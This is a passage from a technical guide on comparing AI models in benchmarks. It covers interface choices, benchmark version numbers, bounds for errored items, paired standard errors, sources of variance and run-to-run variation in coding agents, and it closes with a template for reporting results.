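Epoch AI's warning is mainly about scaffolds, while its advice about native software is about the connection to the model, so an evaluator can follow both by running one standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, over native connections. Inspect makes this easy because the same task code can use OpenAI's Responses API for GPT-5 and later and Anthropic's own API for Claude.

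The reported losses for MiniMax's M2 and GPT-5 are evidence that a common connection does not affect all models equally. This weakens the best argument for using one, which is that any loss it causes is at least the same for every model.

However, native connections also introduce differences. Inspect's `computer` tool, which lets a model operate a screen and mouse, uses Anthropic's newer set of computer tools for Claude Opus 5.5 and an older tool for Claude Opus 5, so comparing the two models also means comparing the tools. In this case, the evaluator can remove the difference by forcing Opus 5 to use the newer set. The hosting service matters too, because both models use the older tool on Amazon Bedrock.

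A reasonable rule is to use native features that preserve what the model has already produced, such as its reasoning and the exact form of its tool calls. Features that add an ability, such as a provider's own web search or retries of malformed calls, should be the same for all models or turned off. Some features are hard to classify, such as condensing a long conversation, which preserves part of it but makes the result depend on how well the provider condenses.

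When the choice of interface could decide the ranking, the evaluator can test the models through both kinds. If the same model wins each time, the choice doesn't matter for that comparison. If the order changes, readers need both results, because which model is better then depends on how they plan to use it.

### Version numbers for benchmarks

A careful protocol can't make two scores comparable if the benchmark changed between them. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers that indicate what to do with old results. Each version has three numbers, as in 4.0.0:

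| Number that increases | Kind of change | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First | Tasks, prompts, tools, data or the agent's resources | Rerun the agents |
| Second | The code that checks the work, such as a test that was too strict | Regrade the saved work |
| Third | Documentation and other changes that shouldn't affect scores | Reuse the scores |

The move from Terminal-Bench 3.0 to 4.0 changed the time, memory and processing power available to agents, so it required new runs. Version 4.0 also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight were "saturated", meaning every model in the latest generation of every family had solved them in all five attempts. Two others had public solutions, two led to refusals, and two had quality or compatibility problems.

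Removing tasks wouldn't by itself require new runs, because anyone with the results for each task could recalculate the old scores without the removed tasks. But the published totals can't be compared directly. Dropping a task that every model solves lowers every model's average, so a model can score lower on 4.0 than on 3.0 without performing worse.

Terminal-Bench counts pinning a moving dependency (fixing the version of outside software that a task installs) as a change that leaves old scores valid. This is debatable, because if earlier agents received different versions of that software, some of them may have faced a slightly easier or harder task.

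An evaluator can regrade a run only if they saved what the model produced. For a written answer, this is the raw reply, which is why the adapter contract includes it. For an agent, the checking code may need the files the agent left behind, so the evaluator has to save those too.

The same rule works for changes to a harness. Applied to Inspect's releases of October 2026, it gives results like these:

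| Version | Change | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.287 | Long Gemini replies no longer stop at an output cap | Rerun Gemini on tests with long replies |
| 0.3.278 | Prompts that combine text and images keep their original order | Rerun affected tests with images |
| 0.3.277 | Two scorers no longer give full marks when the reference answer is empty after clean-up | Regrade affected tests |
| 0.3.286 | The log viewer shows all of a sample's terminals together | Reuse |

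Inspect's version numbers don't reflect this distinction, since all four changes increased only the last number. An evaluator who adds new models to an old leaderboard therefore has to read the list of changes, or keep using the harness version that produced the original scores.

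## Analysing and reporting results with errors in them

If some items still have no result after every planned rerun, the analysis has to show how much the missing results could change the comparison, and keep that uncertainty separate from random variation.

### Bounds for missing results

Suppose an evaluator gives the same 500 items to models A and B. A gets 400 right and has 5 errored items, while B gets 385 right and has 25 errored items.

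| Errored items | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 80.0% | 77.0% |
| Excluded | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| Could have gone either way | 80.0–81.0% | 77.0–82.0% |

The last row assumes nothing about the missing answers. If a model has c correct and m errored items out of n, its score on a complete run would lie between c/n and (c + m)/n. A's lead over B would lie between

(c_A − c_B − m_B) / n and (c_A + m_A − c_B) / n

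Here that is between −2 and +4 points, so the results don't determine which model is better, even before the evaluator allows for chance.

The same calculation works on published results. The table shows what it gives for four models from Puzzling-Bench, based on the scores and error counts Sharma and colleagues report.

| Model | Errored puzzles | Published score (errors excluded) | Bounds on all 255 puzzles | Score on the 193 puzzles every model completed |
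|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 74.8% | 73.3–75.3% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 66.1% | 65.9–66.3% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 | 62.9% | 57.3–66.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 67.9% |

GPT-6.1 Sol beats Opus 5.5 by at least seven points on these puzzles, whatever the missing answers would have been. The order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain. Opus 4.8 ranks higher in the published results, but it would have to solve 7 of its 23 missing puzzles to tie with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 193 puzzles that all nine models completed, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by four, which could easily be chance.

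Comparing models only on items that all of them completed is fair in that every model answers the same questions. But it removed 62 puzzles here, and all four models scored higher on the rest, so the removed puzzles were probably harder than average. One unreliable backend can also remove many items from every other model's score.

### When narrower assumptions are justified

Worst-case bounds include some unlikely outcomes, such as B solving all 25 of its missing items when it solved 81% of the others. An evaluator can narrow the bounds with evidence about why the items failed.

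Excluding the missing items is reasonable if the provider refused them all because of a limit on requests per minute. If they are missing because of timeouts, which tend to affect harder items, the evaluator might assume only that B would have done no better on them than on the others. That lowers the top of B's range only from 82.0% to 81.1%, so the ranking remains uncertain.

It helps to calculate what would change the conclusion. A stays ahead in every case if B would have solved fewer than 15 of its 25 missing items, or 60%. When Sharma and colleagues reran errored puzzles, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 solved at most 25% of the recovered puzzles. If rerunning B's missing items gave a similar result, the evaluator could reasonably conclude that missing results don't explain A's lead. Using the 25% figure from another benchmark instead of rerunning B's items would be much weaker evidence.

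Another model's answers to the same items can also help estimate the missing results. Opus 5.5 failed 28% of the puzzles that every model completed, but 73% of the ones that GPT-6.1 Sol failed. If one model failed most of the items for which another has no result, the second would probably have failed many of them too. Evaluators should choose such assumptions before they see which model benefits, and should also publish the worst-case bounds.

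### Sampling error and pairing

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. If a model scores p on n items, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. With errors scored as failures, A's standard error is 1.8 points and its interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. B's standard error is 1.9 points. If the two models had answered different items, the standard error of the gap between them would be

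√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

or 2.6 points.

A and B answered the same items, so the evaluator can compare them item by item. If only A is right on x items and only B is right on y, the standard error of the gap is

√(x + y − (x − y)² / n) / n

Suppose both models are right on 350 items, so that x is 50 and y is 35. The standard error falls to 1.8 points, and the interval for A's three-point lead runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points instead of −2.1 to 8.1. Pairing helps because a hard item tends to lower both models' scores, and subtracting one result from the other removes this shared difficulty. If ρ is the correlation between the models' results on each item, the paired standard error is

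√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

Now suppose both models are right on 370 items, with the same totals of 400 and 385. The standard error is then only 1.3 points, and the interval for A's lead runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, which excludes zero. A reader who has only the two totals can't tell these cases apart, so evaluators should publish the results for each item or at least the paired standard error. Where neither is available, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score.

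The confidence interval and the bounds measure different uncertainties, so a cautious evaluator adds them together. With a paired standard error of 1.8 points, extending the bounds of −2 and +4 outward by two standard errors gives a range of roughly −5.6 to +7.6.

These formulas can give intervals that are too narrow if the items are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Repeated answers to the same question are related too, so 500 questions answered ten times don't count as 5,000 independent items. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, resamples whole groups of related results to account for this.

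Comparing many models produces false differences, just as testing many endpoints does. Nine equally good models form 36 pairs, and about two of those pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% level. *evalci* corrects for every pair, not just those the evaluator wants to report. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first that is not below its threshold. Only the differences before that point count as significant.

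Small benchmarks need other methods. The formula above gives a standard error of zero for a model that solves 20 out of 20 tasks, even though the model might well fail the next one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, while Wang considers them adequate above about 100.

### Items, runs, days and providers

An ordinary standard error covers the choice of items and the variation between runs, but not a fixed factor such as the provider. Messing divides each source of variance by the number of different examples of it that the test averages over. Applied to N items, K runs of each, D days and P providers, and ignoring interactions between them, this gives

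Var(score) = σ²_item / N + σ²_run / (N · K) + σ²_day / D + σ²_provider / P

N doesn't appear in the last two terms, so adding items can't reduce them. For example, suppose a model scores about 80%, with half of the variance in its individual results due to the items and half due to the runs. Its score also has a standard deviation of 1 point between days and 3 points between providers.

| Design | Standard error from items and runs only | Full standard error |
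|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one run, one day, one provider | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 5,000 items, one run, one day, one provider | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 500 items, ten runs, one day, one provider | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 500 items, five runs on five days, one provider | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 500 items, five runs at five providers, one day | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 500 items, five runs, each on a different day at a different provider | 1.4 | 2.0 |

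Using ten times as many items reduces the standard error that most evaluators would report by two-thirds, but reduces the full error by only about a tenth. Data from one provider also don't show how much providers differ, so the evaluator can't correct the interval afterwards.

Testing a model through several providers is the right way to find out what a typical customer gets. It is less suitable for measuring the weights, because faulty providers mostly lower scores, and an endpoint that matches a reference deployment is better for that. When only the developer serves a closed model, the evaluator has to say that the conclusion applies to the model as run on that service.

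Messing measured the effects of prompts and grading models, not providers, but the results show how large the omitted terms can be. In tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the prompt's wording for less than 0.5%. Using three grading models and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much reduced it by only a further 5%. A small pilot that varies each factor can therefore save a lot of money.

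Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models than for estimating one model's score. Messing, who was estimating scores, found that differences between items made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU, and that spending two-thirds of the budget on repeats gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the recommended design did. Wang, who was comparing pairs of models, recommends averaging repeats because variation between runs usually exceeds variation between items. Their findings differ because much of the items' difficulty cancels out when two models are compared. Repeats have diminishing returns in either case. In an example of Miller's with evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

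The evaluator also has to decide whether to treat the benchmark's questions as a sample. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on those particular questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower because it leaves out the variance from sampling questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without firm evidence that they differ on similar questions.

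### How much agents vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of variation between runs for coding agents. They ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B in one scaffold, for example, averaged 23.9%, but its scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%.

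The standard deviation is more useful than the range, because the range tends to grow as the evaluator adds runs. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two single runs of the same agent would differ by more than four points about one time in 20.

The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. In one pair at temperature 0, both Qwen3-32B runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched the whole folder and solved it. Temperature 0 also changed the measured performance, as DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0 in the same scaffold.

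The number of runs each agent needs depends on the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect, δ. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the number is about

15.7 · σ² / δ²

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

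These numbers apply to differences on the same 500 tasks. They don't account for the choice of tasks, so even 36 runs might not show that one agent is better at similar tasks outside this set. The study used only one benchmark and three open models, and the score of a model that solves nearly every task will vary less between runs.

Variation can be much larger on a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes one task where identical runs scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1. The benchmark resets the software before each run, so changes left over from earlier runs can't explain the difference, though a change on the model's server might. This one example doesn't show how common such variation is.

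Item-level results can show whether something disturbed a whole run. If the results are independent, total scores should have a standard deviation of √(v/N) across runs, where v is again the average of p(1 − p) over the N items. With 500 items and v = 0.1, that is 1.4 points. If the standard deviation is actually 3 points, many items probably rose or fell together, perhaps because the server was slow on some days. With few runs, this check can detect only large disturbances.

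### How far the three-point advice applies

Anthropic advises doubting gaps below three points when configurations are not matched. This threshold is a judgement based on the spread of almost two points across moderate resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on ordinary confidence intervals, which span another one or two points.

Three points may be too low a threshold even on Terminal-Bench, which Wang notes has fewer than 100 tasks. If those tasks are a sample from a wider population, a score of 75% has a standard error of more than four points. An interval of one or two points can therefore describe only performance on these particular tasks.

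Other differences in configuration can have much larger effects. The table compares the rule with measurements from earlier sections.

| What differed | Test | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, from 1× to 5× | SWE-bench, a Claude model | 1.5 points |
| Memory and processing power, from 1× to no cap | Terminal-Bench 2.0, a Claude model | 6 |
| Time and memory limits | Terminal-Bench 2, 13 closed models | 0.7 to 11.9 |
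| Reasoning from earlier turns | Two versions of tau-bench, GPT-5 and MiniMax M2 | 4.3 and 23 |
| Method of reading answers | Mathematics, Llama-3 70B | 30 |
| Provider | GPQA-Diamond, GLM-4.6 | about 40 |

Several of these cases are extreme, and most comparisons will be distorted less. But they show that a gap of more than three points between unmatched configurations can still come from the provider or the adapter, so the three-point rule is only a reason to doubt smaller gaps. Smaller gaps can also be real when the configurations match and the test is large. With 5,000 items and the same pattern of answers as in the first paired example, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 1.2 points.

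Matching test conditions is harder for external evaluators because, as Anthropic points out, they can't easily dedicate hardware to their evaluations as a developer can. A developer's published score for its own model and an external evaluator's score for a rival are therefore rarely produced under matched conditions, even if both used the same benchmark and harness.

### What to report

A report should let readers recalculate the comparison under a different error policy. For the example of 500 items, it could look like this, with invented details:

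| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Developer's API | One named endpoint, fp8 |
| Dates | 2–4 November, interleaved | 2–4 November, interleaved |
| Reasoning effort; output limit | High; 64,000 tokens | High; 64,000 tokens |
| Correct | 400 | 385 |
| Complete but wrong | 88 | 76 |
| Cut off at the output limit | 4 (0.8%) | 12 (2.4%) |
| Parse failures | 3 (0.6%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| Rate-limit errors | 1 | 2 |
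| Server errors | 1 | 2 |
| Timeouts | 3 | 21 |
| Score with errors as failures | 80.0% | 77.0% |
| Score with errors excluded | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| Bounds | 80.0–81.0% | 77.0–82.0% |

Below the table, the report would give A's lead as 3.0 points when errors count as failures, with a paired 95% interval of −0.6 to 6.6. It would also list the exact model and harness versions, the remaining settings, and the number of runs and retries. A reader can see from the counts that 33 of B's items timed out or hit the output limit. The next step is to rerun those items with more time and a higher limit, which a reader would not know from a score of 77.0% alone.

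Official guidance covers much of this list. NAAIMES tells evaluators to record the model version, provider, code version and settings, keep complete logs, and report standard errors or intervals. It also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, so that nobody mistakes a trial for a result. One of the three parts of NIST's draft guidance covers analysing and reporting results. In its work on statistical models, NIST also says that evaluators should disclose the assumptions behind their analysis, which should include any assumption about missing answers.

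The NAAIMES guidance is weaker on errors. It asks evaluators to sort failures into categories, but doesn't specifically ask them to publish the number of errored items or the score under each policy. To detect faulty servers, it recommends comparing results on an exploratory set with the developer's published scores, but the suggested set of two to five items is too small. A model with a true score of 80% will get three or fewer out of five items right about a quarter of the time, even on a perfect endpoint.

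Shared result formats could make reports easier to compare. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one with fields for the source of a result, how the evaluator accessed the model, the settings, the uncertainty and, optionally, the output for each item. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in a default. Evaluators can put other information, such as error counts, in a field for additional details.

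A format can't supply information that evaluators never recorded. Batzner and colleagues have collected more than 200,000 results, and the platform that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of them. A single source, alphaXiv, supplied more than 70% of the results and strongly affects the 98% figure. When each of the 31 source formats counts equally, the platform is present in 27% of results on average, and the temperature and output limit in 23%.

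Item-level outputs are especially useful for finding old errors. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, an evaluation harness, and compared each item with the official results. On one reasoning test, the official replies from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave real answers and got a low but nonzero score.
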